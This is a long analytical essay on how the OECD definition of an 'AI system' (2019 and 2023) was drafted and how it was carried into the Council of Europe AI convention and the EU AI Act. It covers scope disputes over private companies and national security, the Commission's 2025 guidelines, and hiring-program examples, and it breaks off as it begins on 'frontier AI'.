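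States avoided arguing over the meaning of "AI" by relying on a scope phrase, but the Assembly has not defined "military" either, which leaves a second gap. A civilian intelligence agency that uses a model to list buildings and sends the list to the air force could call its own work non-military, though the result is an airstrike. When border guards use a model to decide whom to stop, the classification may depend on whether their country places them under the interior or the defence ministry.

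### Separate tracks or a single process

Separating civilian from military AI has helped states reach some agreements. The Assembly adopted three civilian resolutions without a vote, while each of the military ones had opponents. A single text covering both in March 2024 would have had to address targeting and human control as well as schools and hospitals, and Russia might have resisted all of it. Different rules also apply to civilian and military uses of force. Police must justify every use of lethal force against an individual under human rights law, whereas an army in combat may lawfully attack enemy soldiers because they are soldiers. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe AI's effects on peace and security as a many-sided issue that requires a many-sided response.

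However, comparing the votes exaggerates the benefit of separating civilian from military AI. The civilian resolutions also asked for less than a serious military text would, and governments might have accepted equally mild language on armed forces. Separation also has not prevented newer objections. The United States now opposes both the panel on civilian AI and the talks on military AI because it does not want the UN to govern either, so limiting a text's scope to one of them cannot resolve the US objection.

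The tracks also delay one another. Just Security notes that sponsors of a new military process had reason to wait for the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, but the Assembly's disarmament committee met a month earlier, in October. Small delegations already struggle to attend every working group. A single process would make attendance easier, but if it worked by consensus, as Russia wants, one state could halt discussion of both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons.

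States could narrow the gap over dual-use models without merging the military and non-military processes. Resolution 79/325 limits what the panel does but does not restrict who may use its findings. If the panel reported that language models confuse similar place names, delegates in a military working group could ask armies whether they had tested for that fault. The armies could refuse to answer, and the panel could not pursue the question itself.

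## The OECD's definition of an AI system, 2019 and 2023

The General Assembly could leave "AI" undefined because it asked little of anyone in its resolutions. The OECD's principles on AI are not binding either, but its members agreed on a definition when they adopted the principles in May 2019. They revised the definition in November 2023. They defined an "AI system" instead of "AI" because, according to the OECD's *What is AI?*, a system is a more tangible concept for policymakers. For example, an inspector can examine a program that ranks job applicants.

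The table compares the two versions. The newer one is still in force, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

| Part of the definition | May 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| How it works | No condition | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
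| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the OECD official Karine Perset and the AI researcher Marko Grobelnik gave reasons for the changes in an article on the OECD's AI policy website. In March 2024 the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum, which members' delegates had approved on 15 December 2023, five weeks after the Council adopted the definition.

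### Objectives that nobody wrote down

The 2019 definition required that people define an AI system's objectives. A chess program meets that condition because its programmers wrote the goal of winning into the code. A large language model fits less well, because its developers train it to predict the next word and then to give answers that people rate highly, but nobody writes in a goal such as helping a customer draft a polite complaint. A company could have argued that its chatbot pursued objectives no human had defined and was therefore not an AI system.

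The words "explicit or implicit" rule out that argument. According to the OECD article, they reflect a scientific consensus that an AI system can have either kind of objective. Its examples are a self-driving car that obeys traffic rules without "knowing" that they protect lives, and ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The memorandum also includes objectives that are not fully known in advance, such as those of a recommender system that may learn what its user wants only by interacting with them.

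The memorandum maintains that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development, and that deleting "human-defined" therefore does not imply that machines set their own goals. It also leaves liability to national law. The members therefore widened the category without agreeing to reduce anyone's responsibility for what a system does.

After the change, the words about objectives exclude almost nothing, because any machine built for a purpose has an explicit or implicit objective. A lift, for example, has the implicit objective of taking people to the floor they chose, so other parts of the definition have to distinguish it from an AI system.

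### Two meanings of "infers"

The 2019 version described what a system produces but not how. A payroll program that applies fixed tax rates arguably qualified, because it makes decisions for a purpose that people defined. The 2023 version also requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. This is the only new condition that could exclude much ordinary software, but the OECD's stated aim in adding it was to emphasise the role of input, which can include rules as well as data and can come from people or machines.

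The OECD article describes inference as something a system does while in use. The system takes an input from its environment and runs it through at least one model to produce an output. For example, a neural network infers what is in a photograph by passing the pixels through its layers.

The memorandum says that inferring "how to generate outputs" also refers to building the system, when a model is derived from data. This second meaning fits the grammar of the phrase better. A program trained on ten thousand labelled photographs has inferred how to label the next one, whereas a program that follows a written rule was given the method by its programmer.

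The choice matters for hand-coded systems, which may reason in use without having learned anything. OECD guidance clearly includes them, citing the chess computer Deep Blue. Its engineers supplied the rules of the game, and it found good moves mainly by reasoning about future positions. A system can therefore "infer" without machine learning, as long as it processes its input through a model that somebody has built.

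The memorandum describes a model as "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences". This is close to circular, because a system infers if it uses a model, and a model is the part of an AI system that infers. An earlier OECD document gave a less circular description of a model, as an "actionable representation" of the system's external environment (quoted in Sun, Parker and colleagues, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). This resembles the "world model" in the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, where the model predicts what an action would cause and another part of the system decides what to do.

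The OECD had good reason to change the older description, which does not fit a language model well, because the model produces the answer itself and does not obviously represent anything outside itself. But Sun and colleagues conclude that successive OECD texts added to the ambiguity. That criticism seems right when the aim is to tell AI from other software, although the older test was not strict either, since a table of past sales represents part of a shop's environment.

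### Content, physical environments and adaptiveness

The word "content" makes it clear that the definition includes generative AI, which produces text, images and video. The OECD article calls content "technically" a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, which would mean that generative systems already qualified. The addition mainly saves regulators from having to argue that generated text is a prediction.

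The 2019 list of outputs was closed, but the 2023 list begins with "such as", a less noticeable change that probably widened the definition more. Governments will not need to revise the definition again if engineers build a system with another kind of output. The article shows this change without giving a reason for it.

The members replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" suggested that virtual environments were not real. A program that trades shares, for example, works in a virtual environment but can lose real money. The OECD also wanted to match the language used in other international processes.

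In another small change, the 2019 text referred to outputs "influencing" an environment, while the 2023 text requires only that they "can influence" it. A hospital's program for predicting which patients will deteriorate now meets this condition even if no doctor has acted on a prediction. The words "capable of" later had a similar effect in Geneva on the description of autonomous weapons.

"Adaptiveness" refers to systems that keep changing after their release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its owner. A system with no adaptiveness still qualifies, because the definition states only that different systems "vary" in it. The OECD rewrote this part of the definition partly because the earlier wording, "operate with varying levels", could have described a single system whose autonomy rose and fell.

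The memorandum explains why adaptiveness matters to regulators even though the definition does not depend on it. Suppose a bank tests a credit-scoring program for bias in January and lets it keep learning from new applicants. By June the program may treat people differently than it did in January, so the test is weak evidence of how it treats them now. The memorandum suggests building automatic tests into the adaptation process.

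### Five systems under both definitions

The table applies both versions of the definition to a thermostat that turns on the heating below 19°C, an expert system with 400 hand-written rules for recommending antibiotics, a spreadsheet that forecasts ice-cream sales from the temperature by linear regression, an image classifier whose parameters no longer change, and a bank's chatbot. The chatbot has instructions from the bank that customers cannot see, including one to recommend the bank's own loans.

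| System | May 2019 | November 2023 | Effect of "infers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Covered: it makes a decision for a purpose that people set | Probably not covered | Decides the result, because the device applies one fixed rule |
| Hand-written expert system | Covered | Covered, on the OECD's explanation | The word alone leaves it open: the system reasons but has not learned |
| Linear regression in a spreadsheet | Covered if the forecast influences what the shop does | Probably covered | Leaves it open: the software derives a formula from data, as ordinary statistics does |
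| Frozen image classifier | Covered | Covered | Clearly met: the OECD uses image recognition as its example |
| Chatbot with hidden instructions | Arguable: people defined only some of its objectives | Covered | Clearly met; "implicit" and "content" remove the doubts |

Only the word "infers" can exclude the thermostat, and the distinction is slight. The memorandum's examples of rules inside an AI driving system include stopping if the traffic light is red, and the thermostat's rule has the same form. The car has to recognise the light first and combines its rule with many others, but the OECD does not indicate how much reasoning is enough. It acknowledges that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software. A thermostat that learned when its owners usually came home would be much easier to include.

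The spreadsheet's regression finds the line that best fits past sales, so it derives a model from data, which is what inference means in the building phase. By that meaning, it has a better claim to be AI than the expert system, although few shopkeepers would call it AI. *A.I. go by many names* (2024) argues that linear regression can satisfy formal definitions of AI in general if its goal is only to produce an estimate from a model that somebody has already specified, but not if the goal requires the program to choose which variables matter.

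"Explicit" describes how the chatbot's objective is built into the system, so the definition covers the chatbot whether or not the bank discloses its instructions to customers. Any expectation of disclosure comes from the transparency principle, under which those who deploy or operate AI should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". The bank could argue that a general notice about the chatbot was enough, because the principle does not mention such instructions.

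### Why the members did not wait for 2024

In 2019 the OECD Council asked for a report on the principles within five years. The members had begun work on the report when they decided to revise the definition first. According to the OECD article, they moved quickly because generative AI had advanced and because they wanted to align the definition with rules being negotiated elsewhere, including in the European Union and Japan.

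The timing mattered most for the EU, which was finishing its AI Act. Members of the European Parliament reached a political agreement in March 2023 on what was effectively the OECD's definition, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. The Parliament's formal position in June contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", five months before the OECD adopted either phrase. Karathanasis (2023), in *Defining AI Systems*, notes that the Parliament's definition still lacked "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness".

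According to the news article *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, the overlap arose because the parliamentarians knew a revision was coming and tried to anticipate it, and because the EU institutions later suspended their talks on the definition until the OECD had finished. In late September, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that the EU institutions still had not agreed on what AI was. The OECD's digital policy committee approved the new wording on 16 October, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November, four weeks before an important negotiating session in Brussels.

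Of the OECD's 38 members, 22 also belong to the EU, and their governments were working on both texts in the same months, so it is too simple to say that the EU copied the OECD. For these governments, the definition already mattered to the EU's new law as well as to the OECD's voluntary principles. Countries outside the EU, such as the United States and Japan, had no vote on that law, but their companies would have to follow it. Agreeing on a definition at the OECD probably gave these countries more influence over the law's scope.

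The public record does not show how any of these governments used that influence, because the talks were closed. It gives the dates, the bodies that approved the text and the aims they agreed on. The OECD's report on the principles (2024) cites the Council's papers on the revision by reference number but does not reproduce the discussion, so it does not show who proposed "infers" or whether any member wanted to keep "human-defined". Since the OECD needs the mutual agreement of its members to adopt a text, the adoption shows only that no member objected strongly enough to block it.

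This makes the dispute harder to judge than the one in Geneva, where transcripts record what delegations asked for and how they reacted when the Chair changed a word. The experts' role is better documented. More than 50 of them helped prepare the 2019 principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD published their names. Karathanasis describes Russell as the person behind the 2023 definition. That may overstate his part in a text that 38 governments had to approve, but Sun and colleagues also trace the OECD's definitions largely to the textbook by Russell and Norvig.

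### What a broad definition cost

The 2023 revision changed none of the principles, so it created no new obligations for governments. The principles are recommendations, and many depend on the context, a company's role or what is feasible. If the definition covers the ice-cream forecast, the shop should manage the forecast's risks in a way that suits its role and ability to act, so it would have almost nothing to do. In Geneva, navies worried that a possible ban would cover their ships' guns, but OECD members had no comparable reason to bargain for exemptions.

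A broad definition causes more problems when somebody attaches a precise rule to it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, ran into this problem when it borrowed the OECD's wording for a separate definition of open-source AI. In a discussion on its forum, *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?*, Shuji Sado objected that many of the simpler systems the OECD definition covers are "simply programs". Another participant called the definition "both too broad and too vague".

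That participant gave the example of two spam filters, one built with machine learning and one written by hand. If they do roughly the same job, it seems arbitrary to call only the first an AI system. But if both are AI systems, the hand-written filter might lose its status as open-source software because it fails a test designed for trained models.

The example supports a narrow definition for some rules and a broad one for others. A rule about publishing a model's parameters can't apply to the hand-written filter, which has none. But a rule about appeals makes sense for both filters, because a job offer lost in a spam folder does the same harm either way. If only machine learning counted as AI, a benefits office could avoid the appeals rule by replacing its trained model with a list of instructions, even if those instructions were unfair.

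In response to criticism, the OECD accepts that its definition covers both simple and complex systems, but points out that simple systems can still carry risks. A law that uses the definition may need additional criteria to narrow it, and may regulate some techniques or uses more strictly than others. The definition is meant to leave these choices to each country.

This is a good defence of a definition meant for general principles, but it weakens one argument for sharing a definition. The OECD wanted governments to use the same definition so that their rules would work together. If each legislature narrows it differently, a company may sell the same program in three countries and find it regulated in only two, even though all three laws start from the same definition. The common wording would still make such differences easier to find.

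Another criticism is that the definition applies to AI systems rather than AI models. The Recommendation doesn't define a model, even though a system and its model can belong to different companies. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and only 43 of models. One of their examples is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The data regulator objected to how OpenAI had collected and used personal data for training. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures to it, although the personal data may have remained in the model.

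A company that publishes only a model's trained parameters could likewise say it has not released an AI system, since parameters receive no input until somebody builds a program around them. A participant in the open-source discussion worried about this loophole. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model, for today's neural networks, as the trained parameters and their architecture. A system would be the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This distinction would help a regulator decide which company to approach about a fault, but it would not clarify what "infers" means.

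### The 2024 revision and the vocabulary of agents

Ministers revised the rest of the Recommendation on 3 May 2024 and kept the new definition of an AI system. They simplified the definition of a system's life cycle and added risk management to the meaning of "AI knowledge". They also asked those who develop or operate AI to address misuse and uses the developer did not intend, and called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

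The ministers moved the text on traceability to the principle on accountability. The text recommends traceability of "datasets, processes and decisions", which is more specific than the Geneva drafts. Israel and the United States, both OECD members, could accept the term in the OECD text, although Israel called "traceable" unclear in the weapons talks two years later. The OECD text is not binding and was not written for weapons.

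The number of adherents has grown slowly. In May 2019, 42 countries signed up, comprising the OECD's 36 members at the time and six others, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In May 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) described it as one of ten adherents from outside the organisation. That makes 48 adherents if the ten include the EU, and 49 if they do not. China, India and Russia were not on the December 2023 list, though all three belong to the G20, whose leaders in 2019 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

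The next report on the Recommendation is due by May 2029, but the OECD has already begun to describe newer kinds of system without changing the definition. Its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, appeared in February 2026. The paper distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", terms that companies were using interchangeably. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises the distinction. Agents "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", using tools where necessary to reach particular goals. Agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it over a longer period with little supervision.

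Aranda and Sugimoto compared 18 sources that define AI agents with the parts of the OECD's definition. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. Many left inference implicit. The 2023 revision had added input and inference to explain how a system works, but the people defining agents seldom spelled them out, perhaps because they took for granted that an agent is AI and wanted to distinguish it from other AI.

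The paper also separates autonomy from agency. A thermostat has some autonomy, since it works without anyone's help, but it cannot form goals or plan for the long term. The paper describes four levels of autonomy of action: the system only recommends, acts after a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without any human involvement. These levels would be useful in a law because an official can more easily check whether an AI purchasing agent needs approval before it spends money than whether it "infers".

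This wording does not have the status of the Recommendation. Delegations from sixteen countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, contributed to the paper, but governments did not adopt its descriptions as definitions. In *Agentic AI* (August 2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, still found no universally accepted definition of either term and counted around ten proposals in the OECD's paper.

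The 2023 definition also leaves unclear whether agents that work together are one system or several. Suppose a travel company's agent asks a hotel's agent for a room and a bank's agent for the payment, and the customer is charged for the wrong week. The three agents could be three AI systems with three operators, or parts of one system that nobody operates as a whole. The Geneva description of autonomous weapons is similarly unclear about networks whose parts change from one strike to the next. Aranda and Sugimoto left the classification of such systems to later work, and NICT's Tokyo-based *Agentic AI Project* is now analysing how people use them.

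## The OECD definition in the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

In the eight months after the OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, negotiators copied it almost word for word into two legal texts. One is the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty from the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The other is the EU's AI Act, which applies directly to companies and sets detailed duties for them. The treaty leaves each government to choose how to deal with companies. The shared definition therefore did not determine how much each text requires of a company that uses AI.

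The three definitions have the same wording on objectives, inference and outputs. They differ only in the places shown here.

| Part of the definition | OECD, November 2023 | Framework Convention, Article 2 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the outputs | "can influence" environments | "may influence" environments | "can influence" environments |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary" in it | Systems "vary" in it | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
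| Adaptiveness | Systems "vary" in it | Systems "vary" in it | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The Council of Europe (2024) made only one notable change to the OECD definition, replacing "can" with "may", which seems to mean the same thing here. The AI Act requires an AI system to have some autonomy, but its preamble requires only some independence from human involvement, which most software has. The Act also kept the ambiguous phrase "operate with varying levels" of autonomy, which the OECD had just dropped.

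### A treaty that settled its definition early

The treaty's negotiators started from a different definition. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), dated January and published in February, covered "any algorithmic system" that used statistics or other mathematics to do work associated with human intelligence, and that assisted or replaced human judgement. It also referred to each party's domestic law, so countries could have ended up with different definitions. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), from July, no longer mentioned human intelligence. Under that wording, a spreadsheet that averaged exam marks to help a school choose pupils might have counted as an AI system.

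Outside groups disagreed about how broad the definition should be. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), civil society organisations asked for a broad one. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a history of the talks based largely on interviews, reports that companies wanted a clear, narrow one that matched the OECD's.

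Late in 2023, the OECD official Karine Perset presented the new OECD definition to the negotiating committee (Council of Europe, 2023). The committee's draft of 18 December already contained that definition, without square brackets. Delegations could still raise reservations about any provision, but none had insisted on a rival wording. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) cites the quality of the OECD's work and the wish to harmonise terms between countries as reasons for using the definition.

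The same December draft (Council of Europe, 2023) had three competing versions of the clause on private companies and four of the clause on national security. The negotiators appear to have replaced their definition with little trouble, but they could not agree on whom the treaty would cover.

### The argument over private companies

Both early drafts treated public and private AI alike. The United States took part as an observer without a vote, but it and the European Commission dominated the talks. The United States would accept binding rules only for governments and for companies working on their behalf. Congress was still debating AI legislation, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so American negotiators had no domestic law to support a wider commitment. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

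These countries wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover other companies only if a government chose to include them. The Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted an "opt-out", under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them. Governments could have reached the same result either way, but under an opt-out the United States would have had to publicly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty.

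The EU could compromise on the treaty because European companies would have to obey the AI Act whatever the treaty required. The Commission had slowed the talks until it received a mandate in November 2022, partly because the Act was still at a critical stage, and it wanted a treaty that would not conflict with the Act. Hoxtell also reports that many EU governments, including France and Germany, cared more about getting many countries to join than about an ambitious text.

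One of the three versions in the December draft did not distinguish between public and private AI. Another applied the treaty in full to public authorities, with governments to take "appropriate steps" on companies. The third covered everyone but let governments address private risks "progressively". The final Article 3 is closest to the second. Each party "shall apply this Convention" to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors acting on their behalf. It "shall address risks and impacts" from other private actors' AI activities in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose.

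A party can address AI risks from private companies either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by "taking other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, a requirement the Commission fought for. It can change the declaration at any time.

Every party to the treaty must address the risks of private-sector AI, but a government may decline to apply the detailed obligations to companies. Hoxtell calls this outcome an opt-in and in places describes the treaty as excluding the private sector, but the opt-in label fits only the detailed obligations. The explanatory report describes the duty to address private-sector risks as binding and says a government must do more than acknowledge them, though it may use existing laws, administrative measures or even voluntary ones. A government that did nothing about biased lending software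 would break the treaty, but one that agreed a voluntary code with its banks could argue that it had complied.

Before the last round of talks in March 2024, AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI* called on states to regulate companies and security authorities, with the support of more than 90 organisations. After the committee finished, Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said the text did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, those in the private sector. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent".

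The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, had been part of the EU's delegation. On the first day of the final session, EDPS (2024) warned that the treaty could be a "missed opportunity". The Council of Europe's governments had asked for a "transversal" instrument, one that applied across sectors, and the EDPS argued that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict that instruction. The final text partly met this objection, but not the EDPS's other complaints that the provisions were too general to be applied consistently and that the treaty banned no uses of AI outright.

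The argument for the compromise is that a stricter treaty would have lost the United States and perhaps others. But the critics were right about how much the countries that wanted stricter rules conceded, because a government that doesn't want to regulate its companies can satisfy Article 3 by doing very little.

### National security and defence

The two sides reversed positions on national security, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover. American officials reasoned that governments with poor human rights records could otherwise join the treaty and keep using AI for repression in the name of security. The Commission had no mandate to agree. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and did not want the treaty to cover it either.

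Under the adopted clause, a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". One December version would have exempted only "essential" interests, and only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the earlier wording, an intelligence service that broke human rights law with an AI surveillance tool would arguably have lost the exemption. That conclusion is harder to draw from the final wording, although the service would still be breaking human rights law. Hoxtell counts the reference to international law as a success for civil society, which had feared a blanket exemption.

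The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. The treaty does cover ordinary policing, so it applies in full when detectives use facial recognition to find a burglar. But a government need not apply it when its intelligence agency uses the same software to find a foreign spy.

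A further exemption covers research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A software company that tested a hiring program on invented CVs would probably be exempt, but not if it tested the program on real applicants and an employer rejected some of them as a result.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026.

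Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The treaty is therefore not in force and does not yet bind even the EU. It would take effect between three and four months after the last ratification it needs. Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify under President Trump, whose administration took office after the signing.

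The database shows declarations on private companies from only three signatories. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, and adds that other EU laws may also contribute.

### The annex of techniques in the AI Act

The definition in the AI Act took much longer to settle. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique on a list, which could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The list, in Annex I, had three groups:

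- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Developers know which techniques their programs use, so the list seemed likely to give them more certainty than a word like "infers". The Commission could also have updated it as technology changed, without a new law. But the list's third group covered a lot of ordinary software, such as spreadsheets that use statistics to forecast sales and programs that use search or optimisation to find the shortest route for a delivery van.

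The draft's broad definition of AI would not by itself have burdened the ice-cream shop, because most of the draft's duties applied only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. But a bank that had used the same statistical formula to assess loans for twenty years would have had to treat it as high-risk AI, even though nobody there had ever called it AI. There was a good reason to include the formula, since it could still lead to unfair loan decisions.

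Three later versions replaced the annex.

| Version | How the system must work | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Uses a technique listed in the annex | "human-defined" |
| Council of the EU, December 2022 | "infers" how to achieve its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | "a given set of objectives" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | No condition on technique or inference | "explicit or implicit" |
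| Adopted Act, June 2024 | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "explicit or implicit" |

The Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, removed the annex because it wanted to distinguish AI from simpler software. It moved the first two groups of techniques into the definition and left out the third. Removing the annex would also stop the Commission from widening the law by adding to a list. The Parliament followed the OECD and named no techniques. Its version would have covered the bank's formula and probably much simpler programs.

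The Council of the EU's text contained "infers" eleven months before the OECD adopted the word. The OECD may not have taken the word from there, since earlier OECD documents had described AI systems as using "model inference". The Act's final definition adopted the OECD's sentence, which combined the Council's condition with the Parliament's objectives and let companies work with one definition in several countries.

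The AI Act's preamble still reflects the governments' worry about simple software. Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to execute operations automatically. The treaty's explanatory report contains nearly the same phrase.

### What the 2025 guidelines leave out

The Act required the Commission to explain the definition in guidelines. The Commission published them on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition and the Act's first prohibitions began to apply. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. They place four kinds of system outside the definition:

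- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or drawing a chart of sales
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores them with a formula its programmers wrote
- simple predictions, such as using a shop's average past sales to estimate tomorrow's
- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression"

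The Commission relied on Recital 12, which distinguishes AI from simpler software. It also treated long, established use of a method as a sign that the method was not AI. This is sensible for a shopkeeper calculating an average, since few people would want an inspector to ask whether the calculation had been tested for robustness.

The reasoning is weaker for the last group. The guidelines accept that some of these systems can infer, but exclude them because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Article 3(1) makes inference the test and has no exception for old or simple methods. The Commission similarly excluded simple prediction systems because of their performance, which the definition does not mention. Civil society groups had asked the Commission in January 2025 to keep comparatively simple systems within the definition, since these can also harm people.

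The Commission's chess example also contradicts the OECD's guidance, which counts Deep Blue as AI even though that computer worked in much the way the Commission describes. The two bodies have therefore read the same word, "infers", and reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of machine. The Commission did warn that no list could settle every case and that each system needs its own assessment. That makes its guidelines less arbitrary, but also less useful to a company that wants to know whether the law applies.

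### One hiring program under both texts

Suppose a company receives 3,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys a neural network that a software firm has trained on ten years of earlier hiring decisions. The network scores each application and rejects the 2,500 with the lowest scores before anyone reads them. It is an AI system under both the convention and the Act because it infers from its input how to generate a score.

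The AI Act lists systems that filter job applications as high-risk. A firm that sells such a system cannot avoid this by calling the screening a minor task, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk. The firm must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and register the system in an EU database. It checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor. An employer that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. A company that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

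The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these high-risk duties to take effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. The proposal would have changed what companies had to do and when, but not the definition of AI in Article 3(1).

The treaty imposes no direct obligations on either company. The explanatory report lists staff recruitment among the uses whose effects governments should consider, but a private employer is covered by the clause that lets each government choose its measures. The table assumes the treaty is in force and all three signatories with declarations have ratified it.

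| Where the company hires | What the treaty requires for this program |
|---|---|
| EU | The principles and obligations, which the EU applies through the AI Act |
| Norway | The principles and obligations, in a form that suits Norwegian law |
| Ukraine | Measures of Ukraine's choice that address the risks |

Even in Norway, the government would have a good deal of freedom in how it met the treaty's obligations. The treaty requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, for example, but does not specify how long an employer must keep logs. Governments may also "adopt or maintain" measures, so an existing law against discrimination could meet some of the requirements. A government would lose the choice between the treaty's obligations and other measures if its health ministry used the program to hire nurses, or paid a recruitment agency to screen applicants with it.

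The two texts differ in more than their scope clauses. The EU has courts, regulators and a single market, while the treaty had to suit countries with very different laws. All these differences lie outside the definition. They may also explain why the treaty's negotiators accepted the OECD's wording quickly, while the EU's legislators argued over theirs for more than two years. A government that can choose its own measures has much less reason to fight over what counts as AI than a company facing a fine of €15 million.

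The definition becomes decisive if the software firm replaces its neural network with logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Suppose the new program has learned from past decisions to compute

$$z = -2 + 0.4 \times \text{years of experience} - 0.9 \times \text{career gap}$$

where the career gap counts as 1 if the applicant has one and 0 if not. The program converts this into a probability of being hired, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and rejects anyone below 40%. An applicant with five years of experience scores 50%. The same applicant with a career gap scores 29% and is out. If more women than men have taken time off to raise children, the program will reject more women with the same experience.

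The formula derives its weights from data, so it infers in the OECD's sense. Whether it is an AI system under the Act depends on how one reads the Commission's sentence about logistic regression. The sentence could exclude every program that uses the method, or only systems that help to carry out or speed up such calculations. A program that decides who gets an interview does more than that, so the second reading would not exclude it. The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, because under the first the firm could escape every high-risk duty by switching to an older method that treats the applicants no better.

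The first reading would also create a problem for the EU under the treaty. According to the Council of Europe, parties may make the definition more specific in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". The EU has promised to apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. If the Act did not cover the formula, the EU would have to rely on other laws, such as its rules against sex discrimination at work and its data protection regulation. That regulation restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, whatever technique produces them.

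## Frontier, advanced and general-purpose AI: the terms of the AI summits

The OECD's definition of an AI system covers a bank's chatbot and, on most readings, a hiring formula with two variables. In 2023 several governments wanted to discuss only the most powerful models and needed a name for them. The British government, which hosted the first AI summit that November, chose "frontier AI". The term came from the companies building the models and from researchers close to those companies.

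### A word from the companies

Three definitions appeared in July 2023 alone. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

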